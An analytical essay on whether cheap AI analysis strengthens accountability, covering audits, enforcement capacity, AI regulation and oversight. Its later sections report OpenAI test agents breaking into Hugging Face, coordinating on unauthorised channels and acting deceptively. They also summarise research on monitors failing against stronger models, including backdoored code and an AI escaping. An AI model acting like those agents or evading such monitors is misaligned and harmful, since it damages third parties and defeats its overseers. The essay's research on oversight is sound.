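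Testing voters would require a different trial. Researchers could audit contracts in 300 towns and divide the towns at random into three groups. In the first group, AI delegates would tell residents privately what the audits found. In the second, local newspapers and radio stations would get the findings, and in the third, only the council would. Two years later, the researchers would compare how much money each group had recovered and whether its new contracts were cheaper. If the towns with delegates did clearly better than those where only the council knew, the optimists would have good evidence that AI can get citizens to act on what it finds. If only the towns where the press got the findings improved, cheap analysis would still be worth having, but it would depend on local news organisations, which many towns have lost.

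## Who has the power to act on findings

Voters can remove a mayor, but they can't fine a factory or order a contractor to repay the city. That takes a regulator, a prosecutor or a court, and each of them can handle only so many cases a year. The additive cost model includes a cost of sanction for each case but leaves out this limit.

Suppose factories in one region break pollution rules 1,000 times a year. Inspectors find 5% of the violations, and prosecutors have time for 100 cases. They can prosecute all 50 violations inspectors find, so each violation has a 5% chance of being punished. The regulator then starts using AI to read emissions records and finds 90% of violations. Prosecutors now have 900 cases but still have time for only 100.

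| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 50 | 900 |
| Violations punished | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of punishment | 5% | 10% |
| Share of harm punished, cases chosen at random | 5% | 10% |
| Share of harm punished, worst cases first | 5% | 54% |

Detection has risen eighteenfold, but the chance of punishment has only doubled. The last row assumes that the worst 100 violations cause 60% of the harm. The AI finds 90 of them, and if prosecutors take those first, they sanction the violations behind 54% of the harm. They have time for ten more cases, which add less than half a percentage point.

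So most of the gain comes from choosing the right cases. If the regulator's ranking puts only half of those 90 among the cases that go to court, sanctions reach about 29% of the harm. If prosecutors have no authority over the worst polluter, perhaps because the state owns it, finding its violations adds nothing to the harm that sanctions reach.

Doubling the chance of punishment may also reduce how many people break the rules. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh what they gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Suppose a factory saves $8,000 by breaking a rule that carries a $100,000 fine. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the fine costs $5,000 on average, so the factory gains by breaking the rule. At 10%, the average cost is $10,000, so it loses. If violations then fall from 1,000 to 400, prosecutors who had the staff to punish 100 violators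 can punish a quarter of them instead of a tenth. But factories may also learn that prosecutors only take the worst cases, and minor violators would then have even less to fear than before.

### Finding the worst cases

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when a regulator inspects more often without knowing better where to look, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state with strict emissions limits. Indian regulators can legally close a plant, cut off its utilities or make it install cleaner equipment. But they usually have too few qualified inspectors to cover all the polluting firms, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials.

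In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to extra inspections. Each of the 481 was certain to get an extra inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator couldn't choose which plants in the group got the extra visits. These plants received more than twice as many inspections as the other 479, but complied only slightly more.

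Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In simulations, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on a model fitted to the experiment, but it supports the idea that officials with limited time do much better when they can pick their cases.

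The same study also gives some reason for optimism. The regulator used its information well but knew little about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A model that correctly identified the dirtiest plants could therefore help even without more inspectors. A model that listed many minor breaches would be more like the random inspections.

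Satellite monitoring of the Amazon suggests what better targeting can do. Brazil's DETER system processes satellite images and issues alerts about forest clearing almost as it happens. The environmental authority uses these alerts to decide where to enforce the law. Comparing places with many fines to places with few is a poor way to measure the effect, because officers go where people are clearing the most forest. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation*, used cloud cover to get around this problem. The satellites can't see through clouds, so a cloudy area gets less enforcement for a reason that has little to do with how much its landowners want to clear.

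*DETERing Illegal Deforestation in the Amazon*, an undated draft, found that monitoring and enforcement together curb deforestation. It estimated that deforestation from 2007 to 2011 was 73% lower than it would have been without fines. The exact figure deserves some caution because nobody observed the Amazon without fines during those years. Cloudy weather might also affect forest clearing directly, although the published results held up in several robustness checks.

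The alerts were useful because somebody could act on them. Climate Policy Initiative's *Brazil Knows What To Do To Fight Deforestation* (2019) estimated that a proposed 50% cut to the budget for monitoring and enforcement could increase Amazon deforestation by 45%. The cut covered both activities, so the estimate doesn't separate the effect of losing officers from the effect of losing alerts. But a government that kept its satellites and stopped sending officers to the forest would have little to threaten landowners with.

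Enforcement of this kind can also be very cheap for what it achieves. In *How Better Monitoring and Law Enforcement Saved 60,000 km2 of the Amazon*, the same organisation calculates that it pays for itself if preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions is worth more than 76 cents, and studies at the time commonly used $5. So the limit on cases is partly a political choice, because the region in the example could hire more prosecutors. But prosecutors would be a public good too, and the government that sets their budget may not want them.

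### What courts add to an audit

Ferraz and Finan used Brazil's audit lottery to study how voters respond to corruption and later, with Eric Avis, how mayors respond to audits. When the lottery picks a town, the federal comptroller sends 10 to 15 auditors there for a week or two. They go through the accounts, inspect public works and check that the town delivered the services it was paid to provide. The comptroller publishes their report online and sends it to federal prosecutors, the federal police, the local courts and the town's legislature.

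In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared towns that had come up in the lottery more than once with towns getting their first audit. The towns with an earlier audit had about 8% less corruption. An audit also made later legal action, meaning a police crackdown or the conviction of a mayor, 20% more likely. This increase was from a small base, with about 30 extra legal actions compared with 140 in the towns without an audit.

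Audits increased legal action mainly in towns that had their own judicial district, where an audit made it 35% more likely. The lottery didn't decide which towns had a judge, so those towns may differ in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if an audit needs a court nearby to have its full effect.

Avis and colleagues then tried to work out why corruption fell. Audits might help voters remove corrupt mayors, make mayors worry about the next election, or make them worry about prosecution. In the researchers' model, fear of legal penalties and other consequences outside elections explains 72% of the reduction. Their direct comparisons also support this explanation. Second-term mayors can't run again, so they have less reason to fear voters, yet audits didn't have a clearly different effect on them than on first-term mayors. But these comparisons are imprecise, and the researchers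 can't rule out a sizeable effect from voters choosing better mayors.

They also used the model to predict the effects of different policies. If legal costs rose by 10%, corruption would fall by about 9.8%. If the chance of an audit rose by 10%, corruption would fall by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. Optimists can fairly cite the second result, because more detection does at least as well as harsher punishment where courts already respond to audits. Telling every town about its neighbours' audits would reduce corruption much less, because some mayors would learn that audits were more likely than they had thought, while others would learn that they were less likely.

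In Indonesia, audits reduced theft even though prosecutions of village officials were rare. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. In randomly chosen subdistricts, he raised the chance of a government audit from about 4% to nearly 100% and told the villages before construction started. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the roads contained. Surveyors checked local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid them. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

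About 28% of the money for the roads was missing in villages without the extra audits, compared with 19% in the audited ones. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points across several versions of the estimate. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because villages did about equally well whether auditors came during construction or only afterwards.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but mostly bad paperwork. Half of the villages hadn't kept their expenditure ledger properly, 38% had broken the rules on tenders, and 17% lacked receipts. Missing receipts are suspicious, but they don't prove theft. In Brazil, by contrast, about three quarters of the irregularities that auditors recorded involved corruption, according to Avis and colleagues, although the two countries' auditors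 classified their findings differently.

A cheap AI audit could easily have the Indonesian problem. If it only reads documents, it will be very good at finding missing receipts and inconsistent dates, but somebody may still have to dig up the road to prove a theft. A 90 per cent detection rate, as in the factory example, is much less useful to a prosecutor if most of the findings wouldn't convince a judge.

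The village heads had other reasons to fear an audit. Auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and officials who had stolen money sometimes had to return it in public. A village head could also lose the next election over a bad audit. Olken found the largest effect where the head faced an election within two years. Missing money there fell to an estimated 6%. This is more encouraging about voters than the Brazilian results, perhaps because people in a small village can confront the person who took the money.

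Officials may also have found other ways to benefit. Relatives of the project head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. The average household had a 30% chance. The auditors didn't check who got the jobs. Olken found some evidence that this was corruption, but he can't be sure, since relatives may have been better or more reliable workers.

### When information was enough

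In the same experiment, Olken tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. They already had considerable formal power, because the project received its second and third payments only after an open meeting had approved the accounts. But usually only 30 to 50 of the village's about 2,500 adults attended, and most of those who came belonged to the village elite.

Olken's team gave out hundreds of invitations in some villages, which raised meeting attendance by about 15 people, or 40%. In others they also handed out anonymous comment forms and had somebody summarise the answers at the meeting. Villagers returned about 140 forms per meeting. Villagers in both groups were more likely to discuss corruption at the meetings, and the forms made them slightly more likely to take serious action, such as demanding the money back or replacing a supplier. But missing money fell by only two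 or three percentage points overall, which could have been chance.

The average combines different results for wages and materials. The invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but made no difference to missing materials, and materials accounted for a much larger share of spending. A worker who finds out that the project billed for his unpaid labour can ask for his wages, but if he complains that the road contains too little gravel, the whole village gains while he alone has to quarrel with the village head. Villagers may also have found it easier to notice missing wages than missing gravel, but Olken thinks the evidence favours the free-rider explanation.

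The same difference would probably apply to what AI delegates find. A resident has good reason to claim a housing benefit her delegate finds, but little reason to pursue her $5 share of an overcharge.

Information can also change the behaviour of people who have never been audited, provided they expect punishment. Avis and colleagues found that each additional audit of a neighbouring town reduced corruption by 7.5% in towns with an AM radio station and by 10.4% in towns with local television. Towns without local media showed no such effect. The news alone changed these mayors' behaviour, but it was news about auditors who could report them to the police. Avis and colleagues also cite an earlier study of public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the prices hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15% after the government began to circulate them. This happened during a crackdown on corruption,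 so it is hard to separate the effect of the information from that of the threat of punishment.

Brazil has also tried AI analysis without any official power behind it. Operação Serenata de Amor, a crowdfunded project that started in 2016, built a program called Rosie to look for suspicious expense claims by members of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. Rosie flagged claims such as unusually expensive meals and posted them on Twitter, where anyone could check them and ask the deputy to explain. Volunteers also reported claims to the Chamber. Some deputies paid money back, but the project had no power to make the others do so.

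A politician may well repay the price of a lunch to end the embarrassment, but is much less likely to return $5 million without a court order, particularly if repaying it would look like a confession. Public pressure is therefore most likely to work in small, simple cases, where the evidence fits into one post and the politician loses little by giving in.

### When the public turns against enforcement

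In the factory example, AI speeds up detection, but people still impose the penalties. Fresno, California, tried automating nearly the whole process. The city limits how often residents may water their lawns in summer, and for years five part-time inspectors enforced the limits. In summer 2016, 68% of households broke the rules at least once, but the city punished only 0.4% of violations. Every single-family home already had a smart meter that recorded water use every 15 minutes.

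For *Man vs. Machine* (2023), Browne, Gazze and colleagues worked with the city on an experiment with nearly 90,000 households in the summer of 2018, randomly assigning some to automated enforcement and leaving others to the water cops. Meter readings didn't show whether water was used indoors or outdoors, so the city assumed that anyone using more than a set amount per hour was watering outdoors. Households in the automated group had hourly limits of 300, 500 or 700 gallons. The researchers also varied the fines. The normal schedule was a warning in the first month, $50 in the second and $100 in the third.

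The share of households that got a fine rose from 0.1% to 14.3%. Violations fell by 17% and water use by about 3%. Cutting the fines to a half or a quarter of their usual level did not change how often people broke the rules. This fits the optimists' view that reliable detection can do a lot without harsh penalties, although Browne and colleagues warn that residents may not have paid much attention to the size of the fines. They also think a permanent programme would have had a larger effect, because it would have given people more time to reset their sprinklers or replace their lawns.

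But complaints and disputes over enforcement rose by 1,102%, with heavy water users and wealthier households complaining more often. Automatic fines still create work for staff when people dispute them, and within two weeks of sending its first notices, the city stopped penalising people for 12 days so that its staff could catch up on calls. The researchers had expected some of this and had limited the automated group to the number of households the city could handle.

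The city eventually suspended the fines, weakened the watering rules and adopted new ones that nearly outlawed automated enforcement. It then went back to using water cops. Fresno could detect violations cheaply and had the legal authority to punish them, but it lost the political support it needed to keep using that authority.

Unlike in corrupt contracting, the people fined for watering their lawns were also the voters. Residents might enjoy seeing the city fine a contractor automatically. The contractor has only a few votes, but it can hire lobbyists, donate to campaigns and threaten to move jobs elsewhere. If a council can switch off enforcement when 14% of households get a fine, it can also switch it off when its largest contractor gets one.

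### Who can compel AI developers

The powers to oversee AI developers are much newer than the laws governing mayors and factory owners, which courts have applied for decades. These powers also differ between Europe and the United States.

The European Union has the most explicit powers to act on findings. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and agents. The Commission can demand documents from a model's provider. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

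Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the Commission to a risk, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. An ordinary citizen with a good AI audit has no such formal role, so she would have to persuade the panel, one of these companies, or the Commission to act on it.

In the United States, some of the newest commitments are voluntary. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that technology companies had signed an accord at the White House (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with proper access could learn far more about a company than any outsider with an AI tool. But the accord gives nobody the power to fine a company that ignores the auditor's findings, or to stop it from releasing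 a model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can legally compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions. No voluntary auditor can do this. Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry, though an inquiry isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. Under its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It can seek an order against the company, then pursue penalties if the company breaks the order.

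Good outside evidence could save both the Commission and the FTC months of work. But neither has to act on it, and a company can challenge any decision to act in court. Like the resident with a perfect audit of the city's contracts, someone who finds a serious fault in a model may have no power to get it fixed.

### Whether AI also makes enforcement cheaper

Optimists can object that the factory example gives AI only to the inspectors. Prosecutors could also use AI to organise evidence, look up earlier cases and draft charges, which would raise the limit of 100 cases.

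Suppose each case takes prosecutors 40 hours, with 30 spent on preparation and 10 on decisions, negotiations and hearings. With 4,000 hours a year, they can finish 100 cases. If AI cuts preparation time by 90%, each case takes 13 hours and they can finish about 307. The chance of punishment rises from 10% to about 31%, which could deter far more factories than the original doubling did.

The share of harm that sanctions reach rises much less, from 54% to about 64%, because prosecutors were already taking the worst cases first. If preparation took no time, they could finish 400 cases and raise the share to about 68%, but no more, because each case would still need the ten hours of work that AI doesn't shorten. If the factories used AI to contest every charge and doubled those ten hours, prosecutors could finish only about 174 cases, even with the faster preparation.

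Earlier settlements could also shorten some of that remaining time, and so could automatic penalties. A regulator can send an automatic penalty notice for a simple breach, as Fresno did. These notices suit rules that a meter can check, but they are less suitable for deciding whether a contractor deliberately overcharged a city, because the penalty may depend on what somebody knew or intended.

The law also reserves certain steps for people. Before the European Commission fines a company under the AI Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In Brazil, an audit report alone can't ban a corrupt mayor from office, because that requires a conviction. At the FTC, a commissioner acting under a commission resolution must sign any demand for documents and may not delegate the signing.

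These steps are slow partly because they protect people from mistakes and abuse. A government that could fine its critics automatically would be more dangerous than one that had to persuade a judge each time, and an AI system that looks for violations may wrongly flag a factory. But legally requiring a person's signature doesn't ensure that the person reads the document carefully. The FTC has at most five commissioners, and if AI let their staff draft ten times as many demands, the commissioners would have to spend far more time reading or start signing demands they hadn't read.

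## Whether AI-assisted understanding keeps up with AI-run operations

An operation can become too large or complicated for the people responsible for it to understand, even if nobody is hiding anything. A commissioner with too many documents to read before she signs them, or a council whose AI agents award and manage the city's contracts, could ask an AI system for summaries, but those summaries may leave out what they most need to know.

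Three things can grow at different speeds: how much AI systems do, how hard it is to explain, and how much people can absorb. Suppose that each month the city's agents make N decisions that somebody ought to understand. A person with AI help needs h hours to reach a reliable explanation of one decision, and the city's staff have A hours in total. The share of decisions they can understand is:

A / (N × h)

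If staff have 400 hours and need two hours to understand each decision, they can understand 20% of 1,000 decisions. If the number of decisions doubles every four months, it reaches 8,000 after a year, and the same staff can understand 2.5% of them. To keep the share at 20%, AI would have to cut the human time per decision to 15 minutes by the end of the first year and to less than two minutes by the end of the second. These numbers are illustrative, but with fixed staff hours, the human time per decision always has to fall as quickly as the volume rises. Faster reading by AI isn't enough if people still need as long to understand each explanation, and they may need longer if the decisions get more complicated.

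### What a summary loses

Suppose, again for illustration, that the agents produce 10,000 pages of logs a month, and an AI system reads them all and writes a ten-page brief for the council. Each page of the brief covers 1,000 pages of logs. If the volume doubles every four months, the agents will produce 80,000 pages a month after a year, and each page of a ten-page brief will have to cover 8,000. The city can run more copies of the AI to read the extra logs, but that doesn't increase how much each councillor can read.

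A high compression ratio does more damage when the new material is varied. A million identical thermostat readings fit into one sentence, and if the agents simply process eight times as many routine invoices, the brief may lose nothing. But if a brief has room for 50 points and the number of things worth knowing rises from 100 to 800, the chance that any one of them gets in falls from 50% to about 6%.

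Connections between events are especially easy to lose in a summary. Suppose one agent raised the limit for automatic approval in March, and another split a large invoice into two smaller ones in April. Each event looks routine on its own, so a summariser might reasonably drop both. Together, though, they explain how the overcharge got through. Doubts can be lost too. An agent may record that a delivery was probably complete, but the council then reads in its brief that it was complete.

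Optimists can reply that the council isn't limited to a fixed brief. A councillor can ask follow-up questions and read only the pages behind each answer. This helps a great deal when she already suspects a problem, but much less when nobody has thought to ask about it.

### Governing what nobody fully understands

People already run many systems that no single person understands. Engineers divide an airliner into parts, test each part against a standard, and inspect samples. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States sets numerical safety limits for both aircraft and nuclear reactors. The chance of damage to a reactor's core must be less than one in 10,000 a year. A regulator can enforce such a limit on an operator even if no one understands the whole plant.

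Sampling also solves part of the volume problem. If 3% of the agents' decisions contain a certain fault, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including one (1 − 0.97^100), whether the agents made 10,000 decisions or ten million. The city could therefore watch for common faults with the same number of staff every year. But if the fault affects one decision in 10,000, the sample has only a 1% chance of including it. A single $5 million overcharge among thousands of contracts is one of these rare faults, so staff would need AI to identify which contracts to check.

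The city could also make its agents easier to explain by requiring each one to record what it did, when, and under which rule, and by giving each one a narrow job that staff can test separately. Software like that takes more effort to build, but AI has made building software cheaper.

Dividing a system into parts works well only if the parts interact as their designers expected. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered the same afternoon. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. Their staff produced a preliminary report within twelve days, according to *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro* (2010). The staff's full account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, came out on 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

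Regulators traced the trigger of the May 6 flash crash to a trader who was selling 75,000 futures contracts to hedge an existing position. The trader used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Markets were already nervous and buyers were becoming scarce. The disruption spread to other markets within minutes. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit". The regulators needed months because they had to explain how a simple program had interacted with everyone else's trading.

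### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR's investigation is a good test of whether people with AI help can understand a large AI-run operation that went in a direction nobody planned.

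Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted the investigation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, and METR published the results on 26 August, 44 days after the end of the period they investigated.

The investigators worked with OpenAI's permission and largely on its terms. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, agreed the seven questions they would answer, and could redact anything that wasn't public. They couldn't search its systems themselves, though it gave them more data when they asked. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also admits that it made some judgement calls in drafting partly because it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

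A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the online forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and wanted a law to compel companies that refused.

Other outsiders saw some of the evidence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. METR didn't see that report before publication or try to confirm its claims.

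The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions, written reasoning and messages. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged only one million, they would fill about 2.6 million pages, at the 500 tokens a page assumed for the city's files. One person reading a page every two minutes would need roughly fifty working years to finish.

So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, AI could in principle have read the 2.6 million pages once in less than four minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, which is eight times the cost of the human investigation in the city example and more than any volunteer would have paid.

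The AI agents could handle the volume of transcripts, but the investigators struggled to keep up with the agents' analysis. It was meant to save them reading, but it ran to well over a thousand pages, was often hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour, and didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

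The analysis also contained mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its account didn't make clear that the agent had acted deceptively. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and expects there are others it hasn't found. The reasoning that AI models write down also seems to be getting harder for people to read, and METR could only guess at what some passages meant.

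METR doesn't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, and it can't rule out that agents had deleted or altered some of the messages. The agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. METR had said beforehand that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

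### What went well

The same investigation also supports the optimists. METR says it would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. The investigators answered most of their questions, which three people could not have done by reading the material themselves.

The investigators also learned, by sampling a few hundred messages, that they were about to draw conclusions from a minority of the evidence. On their second visit, they had only about 285 transcripts and didn't know how much they were missing. They had an AI agent take 100 random messages and look for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and it found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided a much fuller set. When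 the investigators repeated the check on that set, they matched 99 of 100 messages to a likely author.

If 3% of messages had come from agents outside the final set, the check's sample of 100 would still have shown one miss or none about a fifth of the time. The check measured only whether the records were nearly complete, and the investigators could have had every transcript and still misunderstood what the agents were doing.

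Some of the difficulty was avoidable. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run, but not for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those in the time available. The investigators had to estimate them from clues, such as when an agent checked the clock. In a test against known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. If OpenAI had recorded the time of every action, the investigators could have spent the hours they used for estimating on other work. This supports the optimists' claim that good design can make AI systems easier to explain.

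According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. They reconstructed the attack's timeline and identified which passwords and other credentials the attackers had touched. But when Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had driven the attack.

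OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents were responsible for the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. AI helped each company work through its own records, but neither company's records covered the whole incident.

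METR took less than a third as long as regulators needed to investigate the Flash Crash, as optimists would predict. But the comparison is loose because the regulators had to explain events across whole markets, while METR answered seven questions about one company's agents.

### When people stop reading the code

An investigation after a disaster gets far more attention than ordinary work does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies everyday oversight at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the product.

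By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, and about 90% of them were labeled as AI-written. It had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so the number of changes per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies the researchers' percentages to a baseline of 100 changes in early 2025.

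| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that nobody looked at rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it. But if comments are a fair sign of careful reading, reviewers were already doing about as much of it as they could or wanted to.

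The software doesn't seem to have got worse. The company didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and neither did developers who took up AI. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a repair than a new feature. This supports the optimistic view that AI review and automatic tests can replace a lot of human reading without an obvious drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that these measures could miss hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which gave its engineers AI tools without spending limits.

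The company's customers may only need its software to work, but oversight sometimes also requires someone who can explain it, because a court or a council may ask why a system treated somebody as it did. If no person ever read the code, an investigator has to work out the answer from scratch, perhaps two years later.

The study also gives a rough idea of how fast volume grows in practice. The number of changes doubled about every eight months, half as fast as the illustration above assumed. But the AI work behind each change grew much faster. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while changes per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending is an imperfect measure of activity, since some models cost more than others. Still, anyone tracing how a change came about would probably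 have far more agent activity to go through than a year earlier.

### When the AI doing the checking is weaker

Explanation can also get harder because the system under scrutiny is more capable than the one examining it. Engels and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, and they rated the players with the Elo system that chess uses. The overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two players' ratings at that game:

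Chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

A model has a 50% chance of winning against an equally rated opponent and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. Each model also has a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. A model that is 400 points better in general isn't necessarily 400 points better at a particular game, so the researchers estimated how quickly skill at each game rises with general ability.

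The table shows their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability. In these estimates, the overseer can work in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Oversight succeeds only if every stage does.

| Game | The overseer's job | Success rate | Who gains more from greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
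| Mafia | Find the player secretly working against the group | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | Overseer |

The result for Debate looks better than it is, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

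The last column is more encouraging. The researchers' estimates imply that if both sides' models improved by 200 points and the gap between them stayed the same, oversight would get easier in three of the four games, because better models help the overseer more than the opponent. It would get harder in the fourth, Backdoor Code, where more capable models produced working backdoors more often but were no better at getting them past the overseer. These estimates assume a constant gap, so it matters a great deal whether the public's tools stay close to the best models that companies and governments use.

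The opponents in these games were trying to defeat oversight, so an overseer would probably do better against a system that was merely complicated. The games are also much simpler than real operations, and the models were following instructions to misbehave.

Engels and colleagues add that a small chance of failure grows when people rely on oversight repeatedly. If each monthly check has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 69 months. At 10%, that takes less than seven months. A missed overcharge on a road contract may not matter much, because the next month's audit can find it, but a missed mistake matters far more if nobody can reverse it.

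### A trend that would settle it

The optimists' claim is about a trend, which single incidents measure poorly. A better measure would be the share of AI decisions that people with AI tools can correctly explain in a fixed amount of human time. Every three months, a regulator could draw 100 random decisions from a large AI-run operation, such as the city's contracting. A team would then have two hours of staff time to explain each decision, using any AI tools it liked.

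The regulator would also need to check the explanations, since a fluent account can be wrong. If the team thinks an agent chose a contractor because of its low price, the regulator can run the agent again with a higher price and see whether it chooses someone else. The regulator could also add known faults to a copy of the records and count how many the team finds. Without these added faults, a random sample would provide little information about rare faults.

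Suppose the team correctly explains 70% of the decisions in the first year. If it still explains 70% three years later, after the agents' work has grown many times over, people can still understand the decisions as well as before, and random samples can keep the effort of watching for common faults steady. If the share falls to 40%, the sceptics are right that understanding is falling behind, even if the AI reads every log. One bad quarter would be weak evidence of a decline, because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Pooling a year's results would halve that margin.

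The regulator should also record how much staff time it takes to explain serious incidents, and how many explanations still hold after later checks. It would have to compare incidents of similar size, since the worst ones may be getting bigger. If the share of explained decisions kept falling, the city could stop giving its agents new kinds of work until staff could explain what the agents were already doing.

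## Whether concealment gets cheaper too

The logs of the city's AI agents are unintentionally hard to follow because there are so many of them. But a contractor that has overcharged the city by $5 million wants its records to be hard to follow, and it can buy the same AI models as the residents who want to check those records.

| Method | What the contractor might do | Whom cheap analysis favours |
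|---|---|---|
| Burying facts in volume | Deliver 20 million pages when 200,000 would do | Mostly the reader |
| Wording facts for the machine that will read them | Describe a cost overrun in terms that the city's AI system treats as routine | The reader if it checks figures, the writer if it judges tone or argument |
| Designing complexity that is costly to undo | Spread the price over hundreds of linked subcontracts | The writer, unless the city can refuse the design |
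| Withholding records | Keep the delivery logs | The writer |

### Burying facts in volume

In the earlier example, the contractor padded its files from 200,000 pages to 20 million, which raised the cost of having a capable model read every page from $500 to $50,000. A simpler model, at 25 cents per million tokens, could instead read everything first and pass the most relevant 1% to the capable one. The first pass would cost $2,500 and the second $500, for a total of $3,000.

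The contractor can also use a cheap model to write its padding, so price alone doesn't determine whether the overcharge gets caught. But it has to keep 20 million pages consistent, and one delivery note that contradicts an invoice may be enough to expose the overcharge.

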